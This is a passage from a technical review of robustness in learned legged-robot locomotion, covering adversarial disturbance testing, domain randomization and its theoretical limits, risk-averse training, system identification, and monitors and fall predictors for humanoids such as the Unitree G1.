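The harder target was a policy that the winning team had used in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a US military research agency's contest for robots in tunnels and caves. This policy has memory and a map of the terrain, and it rarely failed in the field. Shi and colleagues gave the adversary these limits:

| What the adversary alters | Limit |
|---|---|
| Forward and sideways speed commands | ±0.5 m/s |
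| Turning command | ±0.5 radians per second |
| Estimated roll, pitch and heading | ±3° |
| Force on each foot, in simulation only | ±15 N |

A 3° lean and a 15 N force are small disturbances. If a robot's centre of mass is half a metre above the ground, the lean moves that centre sideways by 2.6 cm. The force is about 3% of the weight of a 50 kg robot.

Changing commands and orientation errors together destabilized the simulated robot on flat ground. The team then fed the same kind of attack into a real ANYmal's software. That robot also lost its balance, and they stopped the runs before it hit the floor. When they scaled the orientation errors down to 2°, both robots stayed up. This agreement between simulation and hardware is the strongest part of the study, because a fall seen only in simulation might result from an error in the simulator. The real robot's own estimation errors added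 to the artificial ones, however, so its total error may at times have exceeded 3°.

In simulation, adversaries that used only commands, orientation errors or foot forces failed to topple the robot within these limits, but those that combined any two or all three succeeded. A laboratory that tested this policy separately against pushes, sensor errors and erratic commands could therefore miss the weakness.

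Near simulated stairs, an adversary with access to the terrain map turned the robot and steered it to the edge before making it fall there. On flat ground, it attacked without this manoeuvre.

Shi and colleagues also toppled a simulated Unitree A1 running a model-based controller rather than a learned policy, using the same limits on commands and orientation errors.

### Retraining on the attacks

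The attacks can also serve as training data. Shi and colleagues trained the competition policy further in simulation, replacing the usual random disturbances with the adversary in 5% of cases. They kept the share low because an adversary that constantly topples the robot can make a policy overcautious.

They then trained new adversaries against the repaired policy. These failed to topple it even with orientation errors of up to 5°, both in simulation and on the real robot, where an operator added pushes by hand. The repaired policy also kept its balance on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, where the original quickly lost it. Across four types of terrain, the repair only slightly changed the average error in following speed commands (by at most 0.008 m/s) and the average joint torque (by at most 1.76 newton-metres).

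Another experiment tested whether random pushes could replace adversarial training. The team trained a policy with random forces of up to 100 N that changed five times a second, then tested it against an adversary with the same force limit. The adversary's well-timed forces still toppled the robot, but they had to be stronger than those needed against a similar policy trained without pushes. Further training against the adversary raised the required force again.

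Retraining mainly repairs the weakness the adversary found. Shi and colleagues deliberately trained a policy only with forces within 45° of the robot's forward and backward directions. The first adversary toppled the robot by pushing it left. After retraining, the policy resisted leftward pushes much better, but a second adversary toppled the robot by pushing it right. Resistance improved on both sides only after a second round of retraining.

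### What a failed search proves

A successful attack makes the robot fall, so it sets an upper limit on what the policy can withstand. The attack on the original competition policy shows that the smallest orientation error that can topple the robot, in combination with the permitted commands, is at most 3°.

A failed attack doesn't prove that no attack of that size can topple the robot. The 2° result came from scaling down an attack that had worked at 3°. An adversary trained from the start with a 2° limit might have found a different sequence that worked, so r could be below 2°. The 5° result for the repaired policy is better evidence because the team trained new adversaries for it, but those adversaries may also have missed a successful attack.

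In the comparison of rewards, the search using the reversed walking reward failed against a robot that a better adversary could topple. Without the torque term, the adversary took 720 training rounds to settle, three times as many as the full version, so an experimenter who stopped after 300 might have wrongly called the policy robust. A failed search is therefore stronger evidence of robustness when more effort went into it. It would help if papers reported how many adversaries they trained, for how long, and whether the same method had toppled comparable policies.

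A search also covers only the disturbances that its designers include. Shi and colleagues did not attack the 208 terrain heights that the competition policy receives, and they acknowledge that their method is not guaranteed to find every weakness. Their adversary also could not use ropes, vines or soft soil, so a policy that survives false orientation readings of 5° could still get stuck on a bramble.

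Each training run tends to settle on one method of attack, but changing the reward can reveal others. When the team removed the reward for tilting and shaking and gave a large one for excess torque, the adversary overloaded a knee motor as the robot landed on one foot. Another setting made the body strike a front leg. *Quality-diversity* algorithms collect many dissimilar failures instead of the single worst one. *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm* (2025) used such an algorithm to generate terrains that made simulated bipeds and quadrupeds fail in different ways, and some of these terrains helped to improve the controllers.

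### Adversaries against humanoids

The 2024 study tested attacks only on quadrupeds. In *Keep on Going*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained adversaries against policies for the Unitree G1 humanoid. Their adversary alters the policy's inputs, and it also alters the outputs to represent motor delays and wear. It is penalized for every step on which it attacks, so it learns to attack when the robot is vulnerable.

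They gave the random disturbances and the adversary the same limits and measured how often the simulated robot completed its task.

| How the policy trained | Success under random disturbances | Success under the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Without disturbances | 77.3% | 0% |
| With random disturbances | 94.4% | 0% |
| Against an adversary | 97.4% | 95.7% |

The main finding of 2024 therefore holds for this humanoid. A policy that almost always copes with random disturbances can fail every time when an adversary chooses disturbances of the same size. The adversary often needed only a few attacks. A brief attack as the robot moved from flat ground to stairs made it fall.

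The G1 result is less informative about realistic disturbances, because the adversary is limited in the size and number of its interventions but not in how abruptly they change. The 95.7% also needs some caution, because the table does not distinguish between a new adversary and the one the policy trained against. The lopsided experiment with ANYmal shows how much results can differ between the two.

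Zhang, Cao and colleagues also found that policies trained against an adversary that attacked at every step lost more performance in undisturbed conditions than policies trained with random disturbances. Penalizing the adversary more heavily for attacking helped up to a point, after which attacks became too rare for the policy to learn much from them. *Learning H-Infinity Locomotion Control* describes a similar compromise for quadrupeds, in which the policy trains against an adversary meant to push the robot into the most unstable state from which it can still recover. Engineers also use adversaries to build safety filters.

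The team tested the real G1's walking on difficult ground, but not under attack, with 50 trials per terrain. On sand, the policy trained with random disturbances succeeded in 73% of trials, and the policy trained against an adversary succeeded in 90%. In a 120-second dance, the policy trained with random disturbances lost its balance after 65 seconds, while the adversarially trained one finished. These gains suggest that adversarial training is useful even for robots that nobody attacks. But no published experiment appears to have repeated the 2024 attack on a real humanoid, so nobody knows how many degrees of orientation error a G1 can withstand.

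### Nature is not an adversary

One objection to these searches is that real terrain and sensor errors are not chosen to exploit a robot's weaknesses. If only one sequence of disturbances in a billion causes a fall, a robot may work for years without encountering it, and the policy's worst case may matter less to the robot's owner than common hazards such as mud.

Shi and colleagues reply that their disturbances are realistic. They compared ANYmal's estimate of its orientation with motion-capture measurements as it walked on flat indoor ground. The error peaked at almost 3°, and they expect larger errors on slippery or uneven ground. This is good evidence that 3° is not exaggerated, but it doesn't address the objection about timing. An error that occasionally reaches 3° is much more common than one that follows a harmful sequence while the commands also change in a harmful way.

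Newer measurements suggest that the size of the error depends heavily on the robot and its software. *Multi-IMU Sensor Fusion for Legged Robots* (2025) tested a robot in fast turns on the spot, with sudden stops and starts. At the most extreme moment, its true roll was 2.49°. A standard method estimated 1.74°, an error of 0.75°, and a method using several motion sensors estimated 2.11°, an error of 0.38°. Both errors are well below the 2° at which the original attack on ANYmal already failed. They cover one direction of tilt in one experiment, so they don't show that 3° errors are rare in general. A better orientation estimate may be an easier defence than retraining the policy.

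The calculation of one in a billion, on the other hand, assumes that each disturbance is independent of the last. Real sensor errors are not. *HuB* (2025), a system for extreme balancing by humanoids, points out that errors from a robot's motion sensor persist over time and affect many of the policy's inputs at once. Suppose that each error has a 90% chance of staying in the same eighth of directions as the one before. If the worst direction also stays the same, the chance of ten harmful errors in a row is at least:

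1/8 × 0.9⁹ = 0.048

That is about one in 21. The worst direction usually shifts as the robot steps, so the true figure for a walking robot would be lower, but testing with simple random noise can still understate the risk by a very large factor.

The humanoid dance project in *From Festival Video to the Stage* (2026) met this problem on hardware, without an adversary. The robot's estimate of its position drifted and held false offsets, so the error persisted in one direction. A policy trained with noise that averaged out to zero followed the false position sideways and fell during long stretches on one leg. It completed its routine only on a foam mat with a person steadying it. After training with simulated drift, the robot danced for 22 seconds on a hard floor without a rope.

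Abrupt commands are most likely when the robot is least stable, because an operator who sees it stumble may swing the joystick one way and then the other.

*Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey, warns that an attacker with access to a robot's video could read the rhythm of its steps and time an attack for when it is most vulnerable. Altered commands within ±0.5 m/s and ±0.5 radians per second were not enough to topple a robot running the competition policy without a second type of disturbance. An intruder who controls the command link could exceed those limits unless the robot's own software enforces them.

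## What randomized training covers and where it stops

Most of the policies in the previous sections trained with randomized friction, masses and pushes, yet some still failed when they encountered ropes, vines or adversaries. These failures follow largely from what domain randomization optimizes.

### The objective and the usual ranges

Let ξ be the list of physical values that defines one simulator, such as friction, mass and motor delay. Training draws ξ from a probability distribution ν at the start of each episode. If V(π, ξ) is the total reward that a policy π earns on average in that simulator, domain randomization looks for the policy with the highest average over all the simulators:

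π* = the π that maximizes E[V(π, ξ)], with ξ drawn from ν

Engineers choose ν, usually by setting a range for each value and making every point in that range equally likely. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (Cha, Cha and colleagues, 2026) lists the ranges for TOCABI, a humanoid 1.8 m tall and weighing about 100 kg.

| What varies | Range |
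|---|---|
| Ground friction | 0.6 to 1.4 times the default |
| Mass of each body part | 0.6 to 1.4 times the default |
| Centre of mass of each part | Shifted by up to 3 cm |
| Rotational inertia of the motors | 0.6 to 1.4 times the default |
| Extra damping in the joints | 0 to 2.9 N·m per rad/s |
| Motor strength | 0.8 to 1.2 times the default |
| Delay before a command takes effect | 0 to 10 ms |
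| Pushes | Sudden speed changes of up to 0.5 m/s, every 4 seconds |

They also add noise and constant offsets to the sensor readings. Other teams choose quite different ranges. For a Unitree Go2, *Walk Like Dogs* (2025) varies the mass of each body part by only 10% but shifts its centre of mass by up to 5 cm, and pushes the robot every 1.5 to 2.5 seconds. Some teams base their ranges on measurements. Wang and colleagues measured a delay of 9 to 12 ms on their Booster T1 and trained with delays of 0 to 20 ms.

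### How often every value lies in range

Suppose that a robot has 20 independent physical values and that each has a 90% chance of lying inside its training range. The chance that all 20 do is:

0.9²⁰ = 0.12

So 88% of such robots would have at least one value outside the ranges. For a 90% chance that all 20 values lie inside, each range would need a 99.5% chance of containing its true value. A robot can still fail with every value inside its range, because training rarely combines several extreme values. If a robot's mass, motor strength and friction coefficient each lie in the worst tenth of their range, only one training episode in 1,000 resembles it.

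Policies often work outside the ranges they were trained on. Cha and colleagues tested their randomized policy in 2,048 simulated runs with the training ranges and again with ranges about 10% wider. Success fell only from 94.1% to 89.5%. If values were drawn uniformly from the wider ranges, each had a 91% chance of falling inside its training range. Counting just six of the values, at least 44% of the robots in the second test would have had one or more outside the training range. If the other robots still succeeded 94.1% of the time, those with an out-of-range value succeeded in roughly 84% to 90% of runs.

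This tolerance makes sense because the policy reacts to how the body moves, so it can correct for a heavy torso without having trained on that exact weight. Changes to different properties can also have similar effects. A robot with motors 10% too weak moves much like one that is 10% too heavy, so a value outside its training range may produce motion that training already covered. The tolerance probably doesn't extend far beyond the training ranges, and it applies only to properties that the simulator models.

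### Mechanisms that no setting can produce

Cha and colleagues show why randomization can't add a missing mechanism. They treat any change in the simulator's values as an extra torque at the joints:

M · a + h + c = τ + e(s, ξ)

The left-hand side uses the default values, and c denotes the torques from ground contact. The extra torque e would have the same effect as replacing the defaults with ξ when the robot is in state s. Randomization changes ξ, but the simulator's equations fix the form of e, so no choice of friction, mass or delay produces the pull of a rope.

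To test this, the researchers added a simulated spring to every joint, which none of the policies had been trained with. Each spring pulled its joint back towards the starting angle with a stiffness of 250 newton-metres per radian, so a joint 0.1 radians from that angle was pulled back with 25 newton-metres. When commanded to walk at 0.8 m/s, two of the three separately trained policies with ordinary randomization collapsed and the third stood still. These policies had averaged only 0.42 m/s without the springs, so their weak baseline may explain part of the failure. But they still walked at 0.17 m/s with joint damping and friction at the limits used in training, which suggests that the springs were a different kind of problem.

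A real TOCABI with modified feet and extra batteries then walked on a gym mat 6 cm thick. It fell with all three randomized policies, although the same training method had worked on the laboratory's uneven and slippery floor.

A missing mechanism isn't always fatal, since the Go1 that had never trained with a rope still followed an elastic leash.

### Rare severe cases and risk-averse training

An average gives little weight to rare events. Suppose policy A earns 100 points in ordinary simulators and 0 in the 1% of simulators where a vine catches its leg. Policy B walks more cautiously and earns 95 points everywhere. A averages 99 points and B averages 95, so training favours A. B would have the higher average only if vines appeared in more than 5% of the simulators.

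Engineers can make the vines more common in training or change the objective. A popular choice is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average score over the worst fraction α of episodes. With α = 0.05, one fifth of A's worst episodes are failures and the rest are ordinary walking, so A averages 80 points. B still averages 95, so it now ranks above A.

Zeng and Dixit (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, trained Go2 policies to maximize average reward while keeping the CVaR above a threshold that rose during training. They ran 15 trials per policy on each surface. They hid soft football cones 11 cm high under the turf, and the robot had to stay on its feet there for 80 seconds.

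| Training objective | Reward per second on flat ground | Success on a ramp | Success on turf with hidden cones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 1.35 | 30% | 55% |
| CVaR, worst 25% | 1.31 | 70% | 60% |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 1.05 | 55% | 85% |

The success rates are approximate, since some don't correspond to a whole number of trials out of 15. But moderate caution more than doubled the success rate on the ramp and barely reduced performance on flat ground, where all three policies completed the walk every time.

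More caution was not always better. The policy trained on the worst 5% failed to climb the ramp in 30% of attempts, and at full commanded speed it stopped advancing when a cone trapped its foot. The policy trained on average reward was more likely to lose its balance at the cone. Near people, stalling is usually better than losing balance, but someone still has to free the robot.

Zeng and Dixit also built a program that tries the policies in turn and usually settles within two minutes on the one that earns the most reward. On the turf, it reliably rejected the policy with the highest success rate because that policy earned the least reward per second. They acknowledge that the program does not account for each policy's risk. Choosing between policies by the training reward can therefore undo the benefit of risk-averse training.

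As α approaches zero, CVaR approaches the score in the worst episode, which is what training against an adversary tries to optimize. Worst-case methods also have a theoretical disadvantage in simple systems. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2025) studies linear systems whose parameters the engineer estimates from data. If the randomization uses a suitable distribution around those estimates, the resulting controller improves with more data at the best possible rate. The best known bound for worst-case design is weaker, and the paper conjectures that this gap is unavoidable because worst-case design is so cautious.

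### What wide ranges cost

Randomization can make a policy cautious, because a policy that can't distinguish a dry floor from an icy one has to walk in a way that works on both. Frey and colleagues describe the result as an average solution that isn't tailored to any specific robot.

Cha and colleagues compared narrow, medium and wide randomization ranges for TOCABI. Masses, for example, varied by 20%, 40% or 60%. In a second simulator with standard values, the medium ranges gave the most accurate forward speed, with a typical error of 0.20 m/s, compared with 0.35 m/s for the narrow ranges and 0.27 m/s for the wide ones. Errors in sideways speed and turning barely differed between the ranges.

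Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) report a more extreme case in *Beyond Domain Randomization*. They trained TRON 1, a 19 kg biped, with loads of up to 20 kg and friction coefficients from 0.05 to 1.5. The policy learned to crouch deeply and walk on its knees. This kept the simulated robot stable, but they counted it as failure because they required upright walking, so their reported success rate of 0% doesn't mean that the robot fell every time.

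### Pushes that arrive one at a time

With a push every 4 seconds, a training episode never contains two pushes within the same second, so the robot never experiences a harmful sequence of closely spaced pushes. It has usually recovered or fallen before the next push arrives.

More frequent random pushes help only partly. The policy that Shi and colleagues trained with five random force changes per second still failed under well-timed adversarial attacks. *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2025) gives a reason from the theory of linear systems. When variation is redrawn independently at every step, the best controller is robust mainly in an average sense. When values stay fixed for a whole episode, the controller has to cope with an error that keeps acting in the same direction.

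Sensor noise that changes at every step has the same weakness, as the dancing humanoid with the drifting position estimate showed.

Cha and colleagues compared two ways of disturbing a walking robot's joint torques in training. One added random forces that didn't depend on what the robot was doing. The other calculated the disturbance from the robot's state, so the same motion always met the same resistance within an episode. With unfamiliar springs at the joints, the policies trained on random forces slowed from 0.72 to 0.06 m/s, and those trained on state-dependent disturbances slowed from 0.83 to 0.36 m/s. The two methods also differed in other settings, so the consistent resistance may not explain the whole gap.

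### What the theory guarantees

*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* gives conditions under which randomization works without any real-world data. It defines the sim-to-real gap as the reward lost by using the policy trained with randomization instead of the best policy for the real robot. If each step earns at most one point of reward, the gap over an episode of H steps is at most H.

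Suppose there are M equally likely simulators, one of which matches reality, and some policy scores within C points of the best policy for each simulator. The randomized policy has the highest average reward across the simulators, so its average loss relative to those best policies is at most C. Its losses therefore add up to at most M · C. Since no loss can be negative, its loss in the simulator that matches reality is at most M · C.

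This argument also shows that an average can be a weak guarantee. An average loss of one point across 1,000 simulators could mean a loss of 1,000 points in one of them and none in the others.

It remains to find a policy with a small C. As in the earlier example with two systems, this takes memory, so that the policy can tell which simulator it is in. The resulting bound is:

gap ≤ constant × D · √(M³ · H · log(M · H))

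D is the average number of steps the quickest route takes between the two states that are farthest apart. Because the bound grows roughly with the square root of the episode length H, the loss per step shrinks as episodes get longer. If the simulators are clearly distinguishable, the gap grows only with powers of the logarithm of H. If the controller has no memory, the loss per step may not shrink.

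The theorem can't guarantee how well a robot will do on a short walk. With ten simulators, D = 100 steps (2 seconds at 50 Hz), a 30-second episode of 1,500 steps and the unknown constant set to 1, the bound is about 380,000 points, although the robot can't lose more than 1,500. The robot would have to walk for about 50 days before the bound fell below the largest possible loss. Real policies may do far better than the bound, so this doesn't mean that randomization works badly.

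Its assumptions are also hard to satisfy:

- One of the simulators has to match the real world. A robot caught by a rope that no simulator contains is outside the theorem.
- The robot must be able to get from any state to any other. A fall that breaks a leg violates this assumption, and without it the gap can grow in proportion to H. The theorem therefore excludes the accidents that matter most for safety.
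- Training has to find the policy with the highest average reward, which practical training doesn't guarantee.
- The sets of states and actions are finite. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) notes that all the bounds its authors know of require at least a finite set of actions, whereas robot commands usually vary continuously.

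When the physical values are continuous, there are infinitely many simulators. The theory then requires similar simulators to give similar rewards, and the bound has C divided by the probability of drawing a simulator close to the real one. If "close" means in the correct half of the range for each of 20 values, that probability is (1/2)²⁰, so the bound grows by a factor of about a million.

### Measuring the robot first

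System identification means measuring the real robot and setting the simulator's values to match. *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* (Rizvi and Tomar, 2026) compares it with randomization on a simulated pendulum. The "real" pendulum had a mass of 2.0 and a length of 1.5, while the engineer initially assumed 1.0 for both. Scores were negative, and zero was ideal.

| Preparation | Average score |
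|---|---|
| No measurement, no randomization | −771 |
| No measurement, both values randomized from 0.3 to 3.0 | −749 |
| 5 measurement runs, no randomization | about −420 |
| 10 measurement runs, no randomization | −344 |
| 50 measurement runs, no randomization | −337 |

The wide range contained the true values but hardly helped. After the values were measured, randomizing them by up to 50% either way around the estimates made the score worse by 165 to 198 points. This may be partly because the policy apparently had no memory, so it couldn't learn during a run which pendulum it was controlling.

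The test strongly favoured measurement because only two values were unknown and the training simulator used exactly the right equations. Rizvi and Tomar expect wide randomization ranges to be more useful when the simulator lacks a mechanism, although measurement can't supply that mechanism either.

Experience with legged robots also supports measuring before randomizing. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026), a review, describes 2018 work in which randomization alone wasn't enough to transfer a quadruped policy to the real robot. The researchers first had to improve the motor model, and then randomized only the remaining uncertainty. In *Achieving Precise and Reliable Locomotion with Differentiable Simulation-Based System Identification* (2025), a simulated robot with default motor values gradually fell over while the real one walked. With fitted values, the simulated one walked much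 like the real one.

Kyle Morgenstein, a roboticist at the University of Texas at Austin, advises engineers to use less randomization than they think they need and to identify the system properly. He also says that a policy rarely needs a history of past readings. This seems to contradict the theory, but if engineers have already measured the robot, the policy has little left to work out from memory. Morgenstein makes an exception for non-rigid contacts such as a trampoline, where one reading isn't enough to predict how the surface will respond. Vines and bogs seem to fall under the same exception.

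*Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell, 2025) analyses methods that fit the distribution ν to recorded motion from the real system. With enough data, the fitted distribution narrows to the true values if the simulator can represent the real system and the recording includes informative situations. A recording in which the robot never slips, for instance, contains little information about how slippery the floor is. If no simulator setting matches the real system, the fit converges on the settings that best explain the recording, which aren't necessarily good for training.

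### Adapting the policy to new conditions

Dai and colleagues compared several remedies on the same simulated biped. They tested it either with a 15 kg load, about 80% of its own weight, or on a slippery floor with a friction coefficient of 0.25. The narrow training ranges covered neither condition. Each test lasted 1,000 seconds, with a new speed command every 10 seconds. The success rate is the share of those 10-second stretches without a failure, averaged over three training runs.

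| Method | Success with load | Speed error with load | Power with load | Success on slippery floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow ranges | 3% | 1.29 m/s | 394 W | 54% |
| Wide ranges | 0% (crouched) | – | – | 0% (crouched) |
| Wide ranges with adaptation from recent motion | 70% | 0.44 m/s | 134 W | 95% |
| Load and friction estimated from data | 96% | 0.32 m/s | 118 W | 0% |
| Policy retrained in a model learned from data | 97% | 0.24 m/s | 88 W | 99% |

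The method that adapts from recent motion was Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA), in which a network infers properties of the robot and the ground from past sensor readings. It mostly succeeded even though it trained on the same wide ranges that had led to crouching, which supports the theory's emphasis on memory. However, its results with the load varied considerably between training runs.

Estimating the load and friction worked well for the load but failed completely on the slippery floor, where the method estimated a friction coefficient of 0.89. Relying on that estimate worked less well there than training over a wide range of values with adaptation. The test floor was in a different simulator from the training one, with its own contact model, so perhaps no single friction value would have reproduced the robot's motion.

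Dai and colleagues propose learning the robot's dynamics from data. They first train a network in simulation to predict the robot's next sensor readings. They then run 20 policies under the new condition for about 30 minutes in total and use the recordings to correct the network. Finally, they train the walking policy inside the corrected network, without using the robot again.

On the real biped, the original policy failed all five trials in each condition. The retrained policy succeeded in four of five trials with the load and in all five on an oiled plastic sheet. The hardware trials didn't include the other remedies, so the full comparison exists only in simulation.

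A learned model can also be dangerously wrong. When the recordings came from a single policy, the network predicted that another policy would walk steadily, but that second policy collapsed immediately in the accurate simulator. Small prediction errors also accumulate. In a separate simulated test, success on the slippery floor was 93.6% with practice runs of 2 seconds and 12.6% with runs of 20 seconds.

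This method suits lasting changes, such as a new payload or a worn motor. It needs half an hour of motion data from the new condition, and the robot may fall while collecting it. If a vine catches a leg for two seconds, there is no time to retrain. RMA could react during the event, but only if its training included something similar.

### Whether more varied simulation will suffice

There are serious arguments that simulation will eventually cover nearly everything. Engineers have added ropes, sand and tiny traps to simulators, which markedly improved the resulting policies. Training is inexpensive, and engineers no longer have to choose the ranges of simulated conditions entirely by hand. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* describes automatic domain randomization, which widens these ranges as the policy improves and helped a robot hand manipulate a Rubik's Cube.

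Cha and colleagues go further by training with disturbances that don't represent any particular mechanism. At the start of an episode, they create a small neural network with random weights that takes in the robot's state and outputs extra joint torques of up to 50 newton-metres and forces on the body of up to 80 newtons. Each new network acts like a different set of unknown physics. Half of the simulated robots receive no disturbance, so that the policy also learns a normal gait.

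Policies trained this way succeeded in 99.7% of runs with the ordinary ranges and 98.4% with the wider ones. All three also crossed the gym mat, where all three ordinary policies fell. These are the best results here for mechanisms that training never explicitly included, and they suggest that engineers don't need to foresee every mechanism.

However, random networks don't cover a rope tied to a post. Their inputs don't include the robot's position in the room, so they can't produce a force that starts when the robot is two metres from an anchor. Their forces are also too small. If the 100 kg TOCABI walked at 0.8 m/s into the end of the 10,000 N/m rope from the earlier example, the peak force would be about 800 newtons, ten times the training limit. Engineers could add position to the inputs and raise the limit, but larger disturbances might make the policy more cautious or prevent it from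 learning to walk.

Adding mechanisms to the simulator also doesn't remove the problem of averages. A simulator with ropes, vines, mud and broken motors contains many more combinations, and each gets a smaller share of the training unless someone chooses to give it more. The policy that walked with joint springs stayed upright under unfamiliar physics but missed its commanded speed by 55%.

More varied simulation will probably keep reducing failures, but success in the training simulator doesn't show which mechanism is still missing. A team could get better evidence by deliberately leaving one mechanism out of training and then testing on it. They could train with ropes, soft ground and rigid traps, test with vines, and repeat with a different mechanism left out each time. Cha and colleagues' joint springs are a small example of such a test.

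## Monitors that detect unfamiliar conditions, and what the robot does next

A robot will sometimes meet conditions that engineers left out of its training, however many they included. Its policy will then output joint targets as usual, without any warning. Detecting unfamiliar conditions takes a separate program, called a monitor, that runs alongside the policy.

There are four common kinds of monitor:

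- A range check raises an alarm when a reading leaves its normal range, for instance when the body tilts too far. It needs almost no computing power but misses unusual combinations of ordinary values.
- An ensemble is a set of separately trained networks with the same job. Their outputs tend to agree on familiar inputs and differ on unfamiliar ones. Running them all takes time, and they can all be wrong in the same way.
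- A reconstruction monitor compresses the readings and then tries to restore them. Because it learned only from normal motion, it restores unfamiliar motion badly.
- A prediction monitor forecasts the next readings from the previous ones and the policy's output. A vine that holds back a leg makes the forecast wrong even if every joint angle is an ordinary one.

All of these monitors need an alarm threshold. A low threshold catches more disturbances but causes more false alarms. A false alarm can be a serious problem on a humanoid because the response may put the robot on the floor.

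### How RAPT scores each reading

Munn and colleagues built RAPT, a monitor for the Unitree G1, from a network that learned what undisturbed motion looks like in simulation. Their public release, *RAPT G1 OOD Benchmark*, includes just over six hours of walking data.

For walking, RAPT works as a prediction monitor with a memory of earlier steps. At each control step, it gives a predicted value μ and an expected spread σ for each of 96 readings. Apart from a constant, each reading's score is:

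score = (reading − μ)² / (2σ²) + ln σ

If a joint is 0.05 radians away from its predicted angle and the expected spread is 0.01 radians, the first term is 12.5. If the expected spread is 0.1 radians, the first term is only 0.125. The same deviation therefore counts much more in a steady reading than in a noisy one.

To set the thresholds, the team had the real G1 walk normally in three one-minute runs. Each reading's threshold is its highest score in those runs plus five standard deviations. The average score across all readings has its own threshold, with a margin of three standard deviations. RAPT raises an alarm if any score exceeds its threshold, and engineers can add a range check. The calculation takes 1.63 milliseconds, about 8% of the 20 milliseconds between control steps.

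Setting thresholds on the real robot stops RAPT from raising alarms about constant differences between simulation and reality, but any fault present during the three minutes used to set the thresholds also counts as normal. Engineers who want to find such faults can set the thresholds from simulation instead.

### How many disturbances RAPT detects

Munn and colleagues tested RAPT in simulation on walking, throwing and two dances, with 15 kinds of fault. They set each monitor's threshold so that 0.5% of normal episodes caused a false alarm. RAPT detected 74% of the disturbed walking episodes, compared with 36% for the next-best method, a reconstruction monitor with memory. Across all four tasks, the averages were 72% and 38%.

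Judging each moment by its worst reading rather than the average was the most important design choice, and it raised detection by 14 percentage points. If one of the 96 readings scores 20 points too high, the average rises by only 0.2.

Even at a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, a robot would have about one false alarm per hour, and the monitor would still miss a quarter of the disturbances. The walking episodes in the public release last up to 20 seconds, so an hour contains at least 180 of them. The rate is also hard to measure. For one dance, the team initially had about 300 normal episodes, and one or two near-falls among them determined the threshold. The team then added 544 more normal episodes.

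On the real G1, RAPT raised an alarm in 56 of 63 disturbed runs (89%) and in one of 15 normal runs. The disturbances included pushes, collisions, loads, delays and motor failures. Fifteen normal runs are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. The true rate could be as high as about 28% per run, because a monitor with that rate would still have about a 5% chance of raising no more than one alarm in 15 normal runs.

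An earlier round of trials suggests that simple range checks detect nearly as many disturbances as RAPT's network. Of 24 disturbed runs, a range check used alone detected 15, the network alone 16, and the two together 18. The network did better on events such as touching a wall or stumbling slightly, which can leave every reading within its normal range.

The 89% is a percentage of runs, so it doesn't show whether the alarms came in time to help. The released recordings from the real robot don't show this either, because they don't mark when each fault began. They also leave out the pushes, loads, collisions and soft ground. Several recordings last only 1 to 22 control steps, or at most 0.44 seconds, because the fault destabilized the robot immediately.

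RAPT can also help explain a failure afterwards. The team gave a language model a summary of which readings had departed from normal and when, and asked it to choose from 21 possible causes. It chose correctly for 12 of 16 real failures, and for 14 when it also had a photograph.

### Predicting a fall

An unfamiliar situation may be harmless, like the oversized load that Wang, Yang and colleagues' quadruped carried without falling. Cheng, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *CMP* that a familiar situation can also be dangerous, because training includes situations the policy never learned to handle. Some teams therefore predict falls directly.

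*SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained a fall predictor for the G1 on 81,920 simulated walks, each disturbed in one to three ways. The disturbances included changing the torso's speed by up to 2 m/s, making a foot slip, adding obstacles up to 15 cm high and delaying the controller by up to 0.2 seconds. The predictor uses only body tilt, body rotation and joint readings, and runs in less than half a millisecond.

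Nobody can say exactly when a stumble becomes a fall, so the team labelled the first two thirds of the time before impact as safe and a short final period as falling, and ignored everything in between. A longer final period gives earlier warnings but more false alarms.

| Final period labelled as falling | False alarms | Warning before impact |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0.04% | 0.29 s |
| 0.2 s | 0.06% | 0.41 s |
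| 0.4 s | 0.16% | 0.70 s |

These rates give the share of stable moments that the predictor misclassifies, while RAPT's 0.5% is a share of episodes, so they aren't comparable. At 50 Hz, an hour has 180,000 control steps, so a 0.06% rate would mean 108 misclassified steps. Ordinary walking should cause far fewer false alarms than these heavily disturbed walks, and false alarms probably come in clusters. But a single false alarm is enough to make the robot throw itself to the floor. On the real G1, the predictor raised no false alarms during gentle pushes.

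Ju, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Continue, Abort, or Fall*, got earlier warnings by predicting whether the current policy would fall within the next second. In simulated front flips, their predictor gave an average of 0.42 seconds' warning, compared with 0.21 to 0.32 seconds for versions trained with SafeFall's labels. It also detected 92% of the falls, while those versions detected 79% to 86%.

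### Continuing, freezing or going limp

RAPT only triggers a response that the operator chose beforehand. In the G1 trials, the options included halting in a fixed posture, stepping back after a collision, and damping. In damping mode, the motors resist motion but don't pull the joints towards any target, so the robot sinks to the floor. No single response suits every alarm. Damping would probably have been a good choice for the H1 that thrashed on its support frame in July 2025, since the line was there to hold it, but it makes a walking robot fall.

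Meng and colleagues compared four responses in more than 5,000 simulated falls.

| Response | Peak contact force | Peak joint torque | Contact with head or hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue walking | 4,036 N | 613 N·m | 99% |
| Hold a standing pose | 3,132 N | 402 N·m | 82% |
| Damping | 3,138 N | 304 N·m | 56% |
| Protective policy | 1,279 N | 132 N·m | 0.7% |

Continuing to walk was the worst response for these robots, which were already falling, but it may be the best option for a robot that can still recover.

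Cutting the power removes even the resistance of damping. In simulations from *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025), robots that collapsed with zero torque had higher accelerations and joint forces than robots that moved actively during the fall.

### Learning to fall

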